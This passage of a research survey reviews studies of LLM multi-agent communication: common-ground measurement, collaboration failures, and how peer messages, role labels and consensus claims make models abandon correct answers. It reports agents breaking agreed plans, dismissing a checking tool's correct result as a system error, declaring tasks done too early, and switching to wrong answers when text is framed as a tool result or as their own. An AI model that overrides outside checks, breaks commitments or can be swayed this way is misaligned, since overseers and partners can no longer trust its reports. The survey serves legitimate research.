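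They inferred beliefs from this record with three rules: seeing is believing, acting is believing, and saying is believing. Under the last rule, a director who says that the blue block goes next to the green one believes it. Annotators also marked whether each person accepted, doubted or denied a claim. A claim became common ground for any two or more people who accepted it at the same time. A doubt removed the doubter from that group, and a denial deleted the claim. Robot B's reply that the table was empty an hour ago would count against common ground here, but in the household study it would add the table to A's belief set.

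Zhu and colleagues then gave the combined record to language models and asked them to predict the finished structure. Separately, they asked the models to list the group's common ground and compared the answers with the output of the rules. They scored each match using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared items divided by the combined size of the two sets. It gives higher values than overlap divided by union, such as 4/7 instead of 2/5 for the sets V₀ and V₁ above.

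| | Match with the finished structure | Match with the rules' common ground |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 as backup | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| The three rules | 0.37 | – |

These are averages over nine groups. Qwen was best at predicting the structure and worst at matching the rules, and the GPT models were the reverse. The rules themselves matched the finished structure only moderately well, so it is hard to say which model tracked common ground better. When a model's answer differs from the rules, either may be wrong about the group. Two of the models are very small, and GPT-5 dates from 2025.

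A tenth group shows how a good score can mislead. It worked for 54 minutes, while the others averaged 7, and failed. Qwen and the GPT models perfectly matched the common ground that the rules derived for this group, but the participants had been so confused that they shared hardly any, so a model that listed little or nothing was correct.

### Models as annotators of each speaker's beliefs

A language model can also read a conversation and record what each participant takes to be true. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) used GPT-5 to do this for a collection of conversations in which one person describes a route to another whose map is slightly different. For each of 13,077 references to a landmark, GPT-5 recorded which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener thought was meant. A human check of GPT-5's records for 504 references found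 no errors in 94.4% of them.

Listeners picked the wrong landmark in only 1.8% of cases overall, but in 12% of cases where the landmark appeared twice on the speaker's map and once on the listener's. In one conversation, the speaker's map showed two vast meadows, and the speaker meant the lower one. The listener, whose map showed only the upper one, asked "a vast meadow?" and the speaker said yes. This is the same kind of mismatch as robot B's folding table, and an annotator who recorded a single shared referent would have missed it.

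GPT-5 also made errors because it could see both maps. In one conversation, the speaker mistook the end of the route for the start, and GPT-5 did not detect that the two people misunderstood each other for nearly half of the conversation. Li and colleagues attribute this failure partly to an "omniscient bias", meaning that a reader who sees both sides overestimates how much each participant knows.

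An annotator who sees only the transcript can attribute beliefs to the speakers that fuller evidence doesn't support. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) had three models track the beliefs, goals and commitments of two people over six conversations, in which one person searched a building while the other gave directions from an incomplete map. Two human annotators did the same from the transcript alone. The researchers compared the models' and humans' records with ones the annotators made using the searcher's headcam video. The models recorded between 446 and 1,510 beliefs, goals or commitments that the video didn't support, while the humans recorded 233.

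The total error counts, which rank the humans below two of the three models, are less useful because a language model did the counting. When the researchers checked one conversation by hand, only 52% of the errors it had found in the human records were real, compared with 73% to 88% for the models' records. Each model had also judged its own record.

A transcript can show two participants agreeing when they mean different things. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that end in apparent agreement in *Illusion of Alignment*. In their example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code, and the engineer agrees. The lead means an old version written in the language Lua, but the engineer prepares for its modern successor, PyTorch. To find such cases, a model writes multiple-choice questions about what the participants have agreed, and each participant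 answers separately, so that different answers reveal a hidden disagreement.

The researchers tested this on 300 artificial conversations with planted disagreements, in which another model played the participants. The best off-the-shelf model, GPT-5.4, reached an F1 score of 49.5%. F1 combines the share of reported disagreements that are real with the share of real ones found. When the model simply listed the disagreements it suspected, it reached 32.2%. When it was given the participants' private thoughts, or their unstated goals and assumptions, it scored between 74% and 84%. The conversations therefore lacked much of what an observer needs to find the disagreements. With two AI agents, an experimenter can usually read both full transcripts, including the parts the agents never shared, so the omniscient bias is the greater risk.

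### Exposure and uptake

Most of these scores assume that a listener believes what it is told. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür add an object to the listener's belief set as soon as a message arrives, and Zhu and colleagues count a claim as believed once someone has said it, unless there are signs of doubt. These rules record exposure, the passing of a claim from one agent to another, but common ground requires uptake, where the listener treats the claim as true in what it later says or does. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) draws a similar distinction for personal assistants and examines whether what a user and an assistant have established survives when software compresses it into memory for a later session. Measures that only add to a belief set cannot detect claims lost in this way.

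An agent that receives a message does not always believe it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), a message from another agent overturned between 1.5% and 32% of the answers that models had got right alone, depending on the model and the task. This makes the alignment gap hard to interpret, whether it is positive or negative. If agent 1 receives the message about the apple but ignores it, the true overlap stays at 2/5 and the score of 3/5 is too high. If agent 1 accepts the apple but disregards three imaginary objects, the true overlap is 3/5 and the score of 3/8 is too low. The negative gaps in the household study might therefore reflect false claims that the listeners never believed.

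An experimenter can test for uptake by changing the message and checking whether the listener's behavior changes. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, did this with messages made of a model's internal states rather than text. They removed the message or replaced it with one that the sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of mathematics problems, messages raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-4B by 15 percentage points. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only the remaining 6.7 points came from what the message contained about the problem at hand. The same test would work for sentences. An experimenter could give copies of agent 1 the message "the apple is on the kitchen table", the message "the apple is under the bed" or no message, and compare where the copies go.

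If the listener still fails, the message may have lacked something or the listener may have misused it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish these causes by giving the same model all the private information directly. In one of their tasks, one agent knows what a customer ordered, another knows the product's specifications, and the question is whether they match. Even when the agents' separate probabilities of a match were exactly correct, combining them gave the right answer in only 44 of 60 cases. A model that received the underlying facts got all 60 right, so the probabilities had left out information needed for the answer. In another task, a model received a complete table of 1,024 entries and had to look one up. It got 22 of 25 right, and all 25 when it had more room to reason, so its errors came from failing to use information it already had.

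Task success is a poor substitute for these tests. Imai, İnan and colleagues (*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, 2025) had pairs of models play a game in which each player sees three pictures and must work out which ones the other player also has. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher (out of 6 per round) when the correct answers were the same for both players, because it tended to copy its partner's guesses. For people, the difference was less than 0.1. People also used fewer than half as many words as GPT-4.1, and shortened their descriptions sharply in later rounds as they came to rely on what they had already established. An experimenter can measure this shortening without interrupting the game and take it as a sign of uptake, but a model could also shorten its descriptions because its instructions ask for brevity.

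Asking the agents separately, as Liu and colleagues did, is more direct, and easier with software than with people. An experimenter can copy an agent's context, ask the copy a question and then discard the copy, so the question never enters the real conversation. The reply still has the limits of any stated answer. The experimenter also has to question both agents, because common ground depends on what each thinks the other accepts.

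## Why do pairs of agents fail to build common ground by talking?

Suppose robot A has a map of the west half of a house, robot B has a map of the east half, and they have to agree on a route from one end to the other. Each robot must describe its own map accurately and ask about doors and walls the other hasn't mentioned. One of them has to combine the two maps, and the other should check the route before they set off. A mistake at any of these steps can leave the robots agreeing on a route that runs into a wall.

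Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, studied these steps with 32 kinds of puzzle, which they divided between two agents so that neither could solve one alone. Eleven models tried the puzzles in three ways. One agent worked with the whole puzzle, one agent worked with the two partial views side by side, or two copies of the model held one view each and exchanged messages. The collaboration tax is the difference

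tax = score of one agent with the whole puzzle − score of the pair.

The average scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Puzzles | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (such as mazes) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Relational (such as family trees) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Constraints (such as scheduling) | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The middle column shows how much of the difficulty comes from merging two descriptions and how much comes from doing so through conversation. A single agent lost at most 0.05 when it had to merge the descriptions, and dividing them between two agents led to a further loss of 0.10 to 0.27. Conversation therefore accounted for 80% to 86% of the total loss. Extra attempts do not explain the single agent's advantage, since it could review its answer only once, while the pairs could exchange up to 50 rounds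 of messages.

### From a claim to a shared answer

To find out what went wrong, Sun and colleagues had a language model describe 700 failed conversations, sorted the descriptions into themes and grouped the themes under four steps. A model then judged whether each conversation had completed each step:

- Grounding: every claim comes from something that one of the agents could see or had said. (This is narrower than Clark and Brennan's sense of the word.)
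- Querying: at least one agent asks the other for a specific fact.
- Integration: before the decisive claim, an agent writes out the combined facts from both views.
- Re-derivation: the agent receiving the answer works through it again before the conversation ends.

In one conversation, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to plan a route across a seven-by-seven street map. Only the second agent could see walls. When it wrote out a combined map, it swapped the rows and columns, so the walls at (3,1), (2,4) and (2,5) on its own map appeared at (1,3), (4,2) and (5,2). The first agent corrected some coordinates but did not question the walls, and the pair agreed on a route that relied on them.

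This pair had asked questions, combined their views and checked the route step by step. The checks failed because they relied on an incorrect list of walls. The first agent had no walls in its own view to compare with the list, so only the agent that had made the mistake could have found it. Agents often can't check whether a partner's report is true, though they can check whether a conclusion follows from it.

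A true claim can also leave out what the partner needs, as the correct probabilities did in Chu and Shen's order-checking task. Similarly, in one of Sun and colleagues' logic puzzles, two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues but never asked for a specific one, and they got only 1 of the 12 answers right.

Other pairs ended the conversation too soon. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move through a maze, and then one ended the conversation before either had described the rest of the route. In another maze, an agent used a single message to write a combined map with a wall at (3,4), propose a route through that square, say the square was open and end the conversation. Its partner could have seen the contradiction from that message alone, but had no chance to reply.

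About two-thirds of failed conversations missed at least two steps, while 13% missed none, so the four steps do not explain every failure. Missing integration was the best single predictor of a large loss, but it may have been a symptom of a conversation that was already going badly. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction for each step to the agents' prompts. All four instructions together recovered 38% of the loss. They then left out one instruction at a time:

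| Instruction left out | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Combine the two views | 36% |
| Give the source of each claim | 28% |
| Ask a specific question | 18% |
| Recompute the answer | 10% |

Most of the benefit disappeared without the instruction to recompute, but almost none did without the instruction to combine the views. The margins of error are about 13 to 15 percentage points, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain. The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck was checking in spatial puzzles, sourcing in relational ones and asking in constraint puzzles. The last two conclusions are weak, because leaving out the instruction to recompute hurt about as much in those puzzles.

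### Agreeing on a plan and then breaking it

In Sun and colleagues' puzzles, the agents only had to agree on an answer. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs agree on a plan that each agent then carried out separately. The agents shared a supply of resources such as wood, stone and gold, and each had private projects that turned certain combinations into points. Each agent could send up to five messages before both submitted their purchases simultaneously. If together they asked for more of a resource than there was, both got nothing. Each game had four rounds.

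The experiments used only scenarios that every model had solved alone, on its first attempt, when shown both agents' projects. Yet when two agents running the same model talked to each other, they found the best joint allocation in 70% of rounds when their goals were fully compatible and 33% when their goals conflicted most. Talking did help, since the figures without messages were 40% and 7.5%.

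Yao and colleagues identify four ways in which the pairs failed:

- They lacked a shared history. When one agent's memory of earlier rounds was missing, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash found the best allocation 6 and 8 percentage points less often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better without that history, perhaps because it used more of its available messages.
- They stuck to early proposals. When a pair had found a workable but inferior allocation in a scenario that stayed the same, it repeated that allocation 29% of the time.
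- They split resources equally. This happened in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds missed the best result.
- They lost track of what they had agreed. A language model that labeled the conversations found an abandoned agreement in 42% of the rounds where the agents asked for too much.

In one game, an agent proposed taking 2 stone and 8 wood and leaving its partner 8 stone and 2 wood. The partner accepted. The first agent then worked out that 10 wood would let it run its best project twice, and submitted an order for all 10. Together they had ordered 12 wood from a supply of 10, so both got nothing.

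The researchers call this "proposer amnesia", but the agent had not forgotten everything. In its private reasoning, it mentioned the amount of stone that its partner would take "as discussed". It seems to have used the agreement to predict its partner's action but not to limit its own. Each agent earned its own points, so some of the other broken agreements may have been attempts to gain more rather than lapses. Yao and colleagues leave separating the two to future work. Either way, an observer who scored only the conversation would have recorded common ground, even though the agreement did not constrain what the agent did.

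To test whether missing information was to blame, the researchers showed both agents all the projects from the start. They did this with pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini:

| | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reward, as a share of the best possible | 80% | 85% |
| Rounds with the best allocation | 53% | 50% |
| Rounds with a costly equal split | 5.0% | 1.7% |
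| Inferior allocations repeated unchanged | 23% | 47% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 15% | 14% |

Giving agents full information removed most of the wasteful equal splits, but it did not make them keep their agreements, and it made them more likely to stick with an inferior plan. Yao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is forming a joint plan, committing to it and carrying it out.

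The comparisons do not fully rule out the other explanations. A model that solves a scenario once may not solve it every time. In a small test of 12 games that also revealed each agent's reward function, pairs found the best allocation 65% of the time, so agents in the larger test may have lacked some useful information.

### When agreement overrides outside evidence

An outside check can catch errors that neither agent notices, but only if the agents act on it. Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, used four tasks in which software gave the agents feedback. They ran 100 conversations per task between two copies of GPT-4o, the only model they tested:

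| Task | What the agents can see and do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract shapes | One sees a sequence of four shapes; the other has to reproduce it without seeing it | 34% |
| Grid | Both see the current and target grids; one can place only X, the other only O | 73% |
| Scenes | Each sees the same scene with different objects missing; they have to find the differences | 80% |
| Map | One sees a map and gives directions; the other moves without seeing it | 55% |

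The overall success rate was 60.5%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the scores. GPT-4o also read the conversations and listed 1,621 errors, which the researchers sorted by similarity. Verification failures, such as losing track of a task's state or declaring it complete too early, made up 34.7% of the errors. Grounding failures, meaning here vague or redundant messages, made up 17.4%. In another 21.2%, the agents ignored feedback from a tool, their partner or the environment.

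In one grid conversation, the checking tool showed that one difference remained. Both agents said that the grids "perfectly match" and attributed the tool's result to "an error in the verification system".

By Stalnaker's definition, the match had probably become common ground. But the two agents were copies of one model looking at the same grid, so they were likely to misread it in the same way, and their agreement was weak evidence. The tool did not rely on the model's reading of the image, so its report should have made both agents doubt what they saw. Instead, they used their agreement as a reason to doubt the tool. The report was the kind of check from outside the conversation that might have corrected the household robots that confirmed moving a nonexistent kettle.

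Verification errors appeared in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of failed ones, so their frequency does not measure the harm they do. Successful pairs may have had more chances to make these errors because they checked their work more often. The errors were associated with failure only after Hernandez and Wilson accounted for the task and the other errors. Ignored feedback differed much more between the outcomes, appearing in 79% of failed conversations and 22% of successful ones. Part of that difference may come from length, since failed conversations ran to the 30-turn limit and so contained more feedback to ignore. Instructions aimed at all the kinds of error raised success to 70.5%, but the researchers added them all at once, so it is unclear which kind mattered most.

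Agents can also override a tool because they prefer their own calculations. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of three agents a solver to help them assign tasks among themselves. With GPT-5.1, the solver's last solution earned 97% of the maximum reward on average, but the group's final choice earned 76% and never exactly matched the solver's. The researchers had turned off the model's internal reasoning, which may have made its calculations worse.

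### False reports and late corrections

Listeners can repair some faults in a message more easily than others. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studied this with a simulated version of Zhu and colleagues' Lego puzzle, in which three directors with different views instruct a builder. The study sorted the directors' faults by the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules of cooperative conversation: say what is true, say what is relevant, give the right amount of information, and be clear.

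False instructions had the most reliable effect on the builder's moves, followed by irrelevant and overlong ones. Ambiguous instructions made almost no difference. This order reflects the statistical certainty of each effect, not its size. The test of clarity was also mild, since it covered only messages with two instructions.

A capable builder can often work out what an unclear instruction means, but a false instruction may not contain the information needed to correct it. GPT-5.4-mini turned more instructions into legal moves than GPT-4.1-mini did, but without a corresponding gain in correctness. The scoring also counted requests for clarification as failed moves, so a builder that sensibly asked about a doubtful instruction could score worse than one that guessed.

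In the same study's tests with GPT-4.1-mini, a single builder that could see all three views added 62 percentage points to the structure's completion in 20 turns. A team in which everyone could see all three views added 10, and a team with separate views added about 6. The drop from 62 to 10 overstates the harm from talking, because the lone builder also had a tool that offered three legal moves toward the target at every turn. The team's builder had to choose among the directors' instructions, with a tool that estimated how much each would help.

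A false report would do less damage if agents corrected it later. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs in which groups of agents debated questions over several rounds. They found failures of recovery or correction in 94.9% of the runs and failures in reaching a consensus or decision in 83.4%. The 94.9% figure is less striking than it looks, because any debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct something.

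Reasoning errors were equally common in failed debates and in 500 successful ones, at 35%. But agents kept a wrong interpretation of the question despite correction in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. Many of the group errors began in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Successful groups also made mistakes, but corrected them more often.

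### Why the studies name different bottlenecks

Yao and colleagues found that most of the planning problem remained even when agents had full information. Wang and colleagues found almost the opposite in their task-assignment problem. Groups of GPT-5.1 agents without the solver earned 80% of the maximum reward when each agent had only part of the information and 96% when every agent had all of it. The results probably differ because Yao and colleagues' agents had separate rewards and acted separately, so they could still break an agreement that both had understood. Wang and colleagues' agents shared one reward, and a leader submitted a single decision for everyone.

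Evidence also mattered most in Pitre and colleagues' comparison of debate designs. Letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 75% to 36% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. A group can therefore lack evidence as well as correct its members' errors poorly. The result does not show that a pair with divided information needs more documents, because these agents debated the same question and did not have to combine private views.

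Researchers also disagree about whether weak reasoning causes these failures. Sun and colleagues attribute the tax to how agents behave in conversation, not to a reasoning deficit, because a single agent can solve the puzzles and changing the prompt recovers part of the loss. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, attribute the failures of independently developed agents largely to a limited understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about their partner's beliefs.

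These accounts are compatible. An agent that holds both halves of a puzzle does not have to work out what anyone else knows, so its success doesn't show how well it reasons about a partner. An instruction to ask a specific question might also help because it prompts an agent to find out something it would otherwise have assumed.

### Do stronger models narrow the gap?

On Sun and colleagues' puzzles, the weakest models lost about half of their score when they worked in pairs, while GPT-5 fell only from 0.99 alone to 0.93. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. GPT-5 lost much more with a weak partner. Paired with GPT-4.1-nano, it scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which agent spoke first, compared with 0.35 for two copies of GPT-4.1-nano.

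The improvement depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues had two GPT-5.1 agents plan a menu from numerical data, the pair earned 96% of the maximum reward and a single agent with all the information earned 97%. When the guests' preferences were described incompletely in ordinary language, the pair earned 56% and the single agent 91%. Newer models also aren't always better at collaborating. In VanderHoeven and colleagues' building task with full information, teams of GPT-5.6-Luna added 13 percentage points to the structure and teams of the older GPT-5.4-mini added 16, a difference within the margin of error.

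Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest current ones may do better on the same puzzles. But in November 2026, Hayler and colleagues reported that frontier agents from different developers still struggled to coordinate, even in very simple settings, when they had no shared conventions.

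## What in a partner's message makes a model change its answer?

Several of the pairs failed because one agent adopted the other's false claim or kept its own mistake after its partner had corrected it. To learn what makes a model change or keep its answer, researchers keep the question fixed and vary the argument, the stated author or the number of agents that agree. They record how often the model changes its answer.

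In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one model discuss 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety. Of these questions, 700 have no reference answer, so a switch shows influence without anyone having to decide who was right. Each copy first answered alone. In every later round it received the question, its own previous response and the other two copies' responses, and answered again. They ran the experiment with each of three small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, whose probabilities and internal states they could read.

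Models also change their answers when they think again without seeing a partner's message. Batra and colleagues therefore ran a reflection control, in which each copy of the model had the same number of turns on the same questions but saw no messages from its peers. The difference between the results with messages and the results of this control is the effect of the messages.

They also needed a finer measure than whether the model switched. Write X for the model's previous answer and Y for the answer of a peer that disagrees. The adoption margin is

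m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer when it has to answer immediately. A positive margin means that the model now prefers the peer's answer. Robot B, 70% sure of the bedroom, starts with a margin of ln(3/7), or −0.85, and robot A's report should raise it by 1.39, to +0.54.

### The switch often comes before the argument

The agents wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Batra and colleagues took the responses that ended in a changed answer, cut the reasoning off at various points and made the model answer there. When they cut all of it, the agent had read the round's message but had written nothing of its own. The share of these forced answers that already matched the agent's eventual new answer was:

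| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading peers | 65% | 52% | 49% |
| Reflection control | 22% | 35% | 13% |

In about half to two-thirds of the switches, the agent already gave its new answer when forced to answer before writing any argument. So although the argument comes first in the transcript, the model was often already leaning towards the new answer. Agents that kept their old answer also gave it when forced to answer at the start in 97% to 99% of cases. Writing an argument therefore seldom returned an agent to its old answer after its peers had swayed it.

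Part of the gap between the two rows comes from the set-up, because a peer's message contains a specific alternative answer, which an agent thinking alone has to work out. The remaining third to half of the switches became readable only as the agent wrote, so its own reasoning mattered in many cases.

A further check on Qwen is harder to interpret. Inserting neutral filler before the forced answer left the gap between runs with and without peers intact, but inserting reasoning that the model had written about a different question shrank it from 43 points to 5. Most of that change came from the reflection runs, which had no peers. Their share of matches rose from 22% to 48%, while the share after reading peers fell only from 65% to 53%. Batra and colleagues conclude that unrelated reasoning removes most of the effect, but the smaller gap is weak evidence about how firmly the peers had influenced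 the model.

### Reasons, bare answers and claims of certainty

Batra and colleagues gave Qwen several versions of the same peer messages to separate the effect of the peer's answer from the effect of its reasoning. Compared with no peer message, the bare answer raised the adoption margin by 0.59, the reasoning without its final-answer line raised it by 1.31, and the full message raised it by 1.95. On a two-way question, Bayes' rule would produce shifts of these sizes for sources that are right 64%, 79% and 88% of the time. Reasoning also had a larger effect than the bare answer on Gemma. It made up 60% of the two effects combined on Gemma, compared with 69% on Qwen.

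The conclusion of an argument is usually clear even without the last line, so the 1.31 probably includes some of the effect of the answer itself. The averages also combine topics with very different results. A bare answer moved Qwen by 2.1 on academic problems but not at all on scenarios that tempted it to deceive someone.

Giving reasons made much less difference in an August 2026 study of 23 open-weight models. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had each model answer a question alone, then asked it again in a new prompt that listed scripted answers from "other AI assistants". On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, four assistants that stated the same wrong answer without giving a reason reversed 22.8% of a model's correct answers. The rate was 24.9% when the assistants also gave a reason, and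 it was higher with reasons in only 14 of the 23 models.

However, the reason was always "It aligns with the standard interpretation," which contains no evidence about any particular question, so an ideal listener would ignore it. But the peers in Batra and colleagues' experiment had worked through the problem. The two results are consistent if models respond to an argument's content and only slightly to its presence.

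Claiming certainty made the assistants less persuasive. When each of the four wrote that it was "absolutely certain", the switch rate on MMLU fell from 22.8% to 18.6%, with declines in at least 21 of the 23 models. Hussain and Nielbo suggest that models treat asserted confidence as grounds for suspicion. They tested only one wording, though, and a user's confidence seems to have a different effect from a peer's. In *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026), a single user asserted a wrong answer to Llama-3.1-8B at four levels, from uncertain to authoritative, and the switch rate rose by about 16 points per level. That scale mixed confidence with claims to expertise, which may explain some of the difference.

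### Whose words they are

In Batra and colleagues' debates, the prompt labels one passage as the agent's own latest opinion and the others as its peers' opinions. The researchers swapped the agent's passage with that of a peer that disagreed, so that each appeared under the other's label with its wording unchanged. They also moved the agent's passage before or after the others to check that its position in the prompt was not responsible for any effect.

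In a separate test, they showed the model its previous response and one response from a single peer, and described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public. The description added that the peer had a strong, poor or unknown track record on such questions. The changes in the margin were:

| Change to the prompt | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
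| Label a peer's text as the model's own | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |
| Move the model's own passage | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Strong track record instead of poor | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Professor instead of ordinary person | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Relabeling a text as the model's own multiplied the odds in the text's favor by 2 to 4. Similarly, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 held on to a visible first answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

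Track record mattered more than status in all three models. That order favors accuracy, because a record on similar questions is more direct evidence of reliability than a title is. A title also did not offset a peer's poor record. But the status effect ranged from almost nothing on Llama to 0.79 on Gemma, so the experiment does not show that models in general ignore rank. Batra and colleagues cite *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), which found that high-status personas persuade more. That study simulated whole conversations between roles of unequal status, so the high-status personas may also have argued differently.

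The model could not check the track record stated in these prompts. In a long conversation, an agent can form its own view of its partner's record. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested this on older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, with six scripted peers. When the peers gave a wrong answer in a single round, five leading models lost an average of 24% of the answers they had got right alone. The loss rose to 31% when the peers had been right in earlier rounds. Nobody told the models who had been right, so they could judge the peers only by their own view of the earlier questions.

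Weng and colleagues then reversed the order, making the peers wrong in the earlier rounds and right in the last. The models only had to agree with the peers in the last round, but they got 47% of the questions they had answered correctly alone wrong. It can be reasonable to treat a claim from a usually mistaken source as evidence against that claim, but here this outweighed what the models could work out for themselves. The wrong answers earlier in the prompt may also have confused the models in ways unrelated to distrust.

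Labels can change a model's answer even when they contain no information about reliability. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models the unanimous wrong answer of seven scripted peers. The models switched on 13.3% of questions with no group labels, 16.7% when the prompt put the model and its peers in the same group, and 7.6% when it put the peers in another group. These are averages over three kinds of group: AI and human, the model's own family and the GPT family, and an arbitrary division into blue and green. Peers of the other color produced the largest drop, to 4.2%. Calling the peers human, however, made no significant difference.

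The same study added a peer that gave the correct answer. This peer had almost no effect if it belonged to the same group as the mistaken majority, but increased the effect of the group labels if it came from the other group. The models switched on 21.4% of questions when they faced a wrong majority from their own group and a correct outsider, more often than when there was no outsider.

Most of these effects shrank when the models reasoned in writing before answering. The switch rate without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and the average effects of belonging to the same or another group were no longer significant. This seems to conflict with Batra and colleagues' finding that agents rarely reasoned their way back from a peer's answer. A likely explanation is that Batra and colleagues' agents had already written an argument in the previous round and could still read it when their peers'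 messages arrived. Soffer and colleagues' models, when told to answer at once, had no reasoning of their own to weigh against the majority's answer.

### Role labels and claims of consensus

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested how much the label on a peer's message (user, assistant or tool) affects a model's answer. They chose 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B, working alone, answered correctly with a probability above 80%, and picked one wrong answer for each. One question is about what Kant held to be good without qualification. The correct answer is a good will, and the wrong one might be right action. Three other small models wrote a few sentences supporting the wrong answer. The researchers asked them for persuasive arguments in some versions and very weak ones in others.

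Llama then received the question and this "jury" of three. In most versions, a closing line said that all three agreed on the wrong answer. The switch rates were:

| How the arguments arrived | Persuasive | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| User turn, unnamed sources, no closing line | 36% | 10% |
| User turn, unnamed sources, closing line | 81% | 46% |
| User turn, named models, closing line | 76% | 30% |
| Llama's own turns, no closing line | 70% | 46% |
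| Llama's own turns, closing line | 98% | 93% |
| Tool result, no closing line | 81% | 75% |
| Tool result, closing line | 98% | over 99% |

Llama changed its answer far more often when the same arguments appeared in its own turns or in a tool result than when they appeared in a user turn. This matches the effect of Batra and colleagues' relabeling. The role label evidently had more influence than the text that contradicted it. Each passage in Llama's own turns began with the name of the model that had written it, and the user turns in between introduced the next passage as another model's view.

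The label also changed how much the quality of the argument mattered. Weak arguments cut the switch rate for named models from 76% to 30% in a user turn, but made no difference in a tool result when the closing line was present. A developer who passes agent A's messages to agent B as tool results rather than user turns may therefore make B more credulous and less sensitive to A's reasons.

These percentages are based on Llama's internal state, not on answers it wrote. The researchers ended the prompt with the start of an answer and counted a switch when the model's internal state there was closer to its usual state for the wrong option than for the right one. When they removed the start of the answer and recalibrated the measure, the rate for a unanimous jury of four in a user turn fell from 80% to 68%. Roughly one in five of the jury's persuasive arguments accidentally supported the correct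 answer, which lowered the measured rates. Excluding the affected questions raises the rate for named models from 76% to 85%.

The size of the effect also varies widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 8% of questions when the named jury appeared in a user turn and on 43% when it appeared in the model's own turns. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 15% and 49%. All four models changed their answers more often when the arguments appeared as their own, so the direction of the effect is better established than any one percentage.

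The closing line had a large effect too, raising the rate for unnamed sources from 36% to 81%. Kumarappan and Mujoo attribute this to the assertion of consensus. But the version without the line also never stated which option the arguments supported, so the line added two things at once. Their tests of other closing lines help to separate these:

| Closing line after three unnamed arguments | Switch rate |
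|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Another AI model said the answer is X | 40% |
| 100 out of 100 sources say the answer is X | 65% |
| The correct answer is X | 70% |
| 3 out of 3 sources say the answer is X | 82% |

A plain statement of the answer, with no mention of agreement, accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Claiming that three out of three sources agreed added another 12 points. Claiming that 100 sources agreed had less effect than the plain statement, perhaps because the prompt showed only three. Crediting the answer to one other AI model removed nearly all of its effect.

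The pattern was similar when the researchers left out the arguments. "The correct answer is X" on its own led to a switch on 64% of questions, while "Three models agree the answer is X" did so on 30%. A model may read an unattributed sentence in a user turn as a statement from the user or as part of the question. So software that drops the sender's name when passing a message between two agents may make the message more persuasive.

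### One peer or several

For a pair of agents, the most useful figures are those for a single peer. Hussain and Nielbo report them for three sets of questions: MMLU, the harder science questions of GPQA, and SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts without offering any options. The rates cover only questions that the model had answered correctly alone:

| Scripted peers | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
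| One wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

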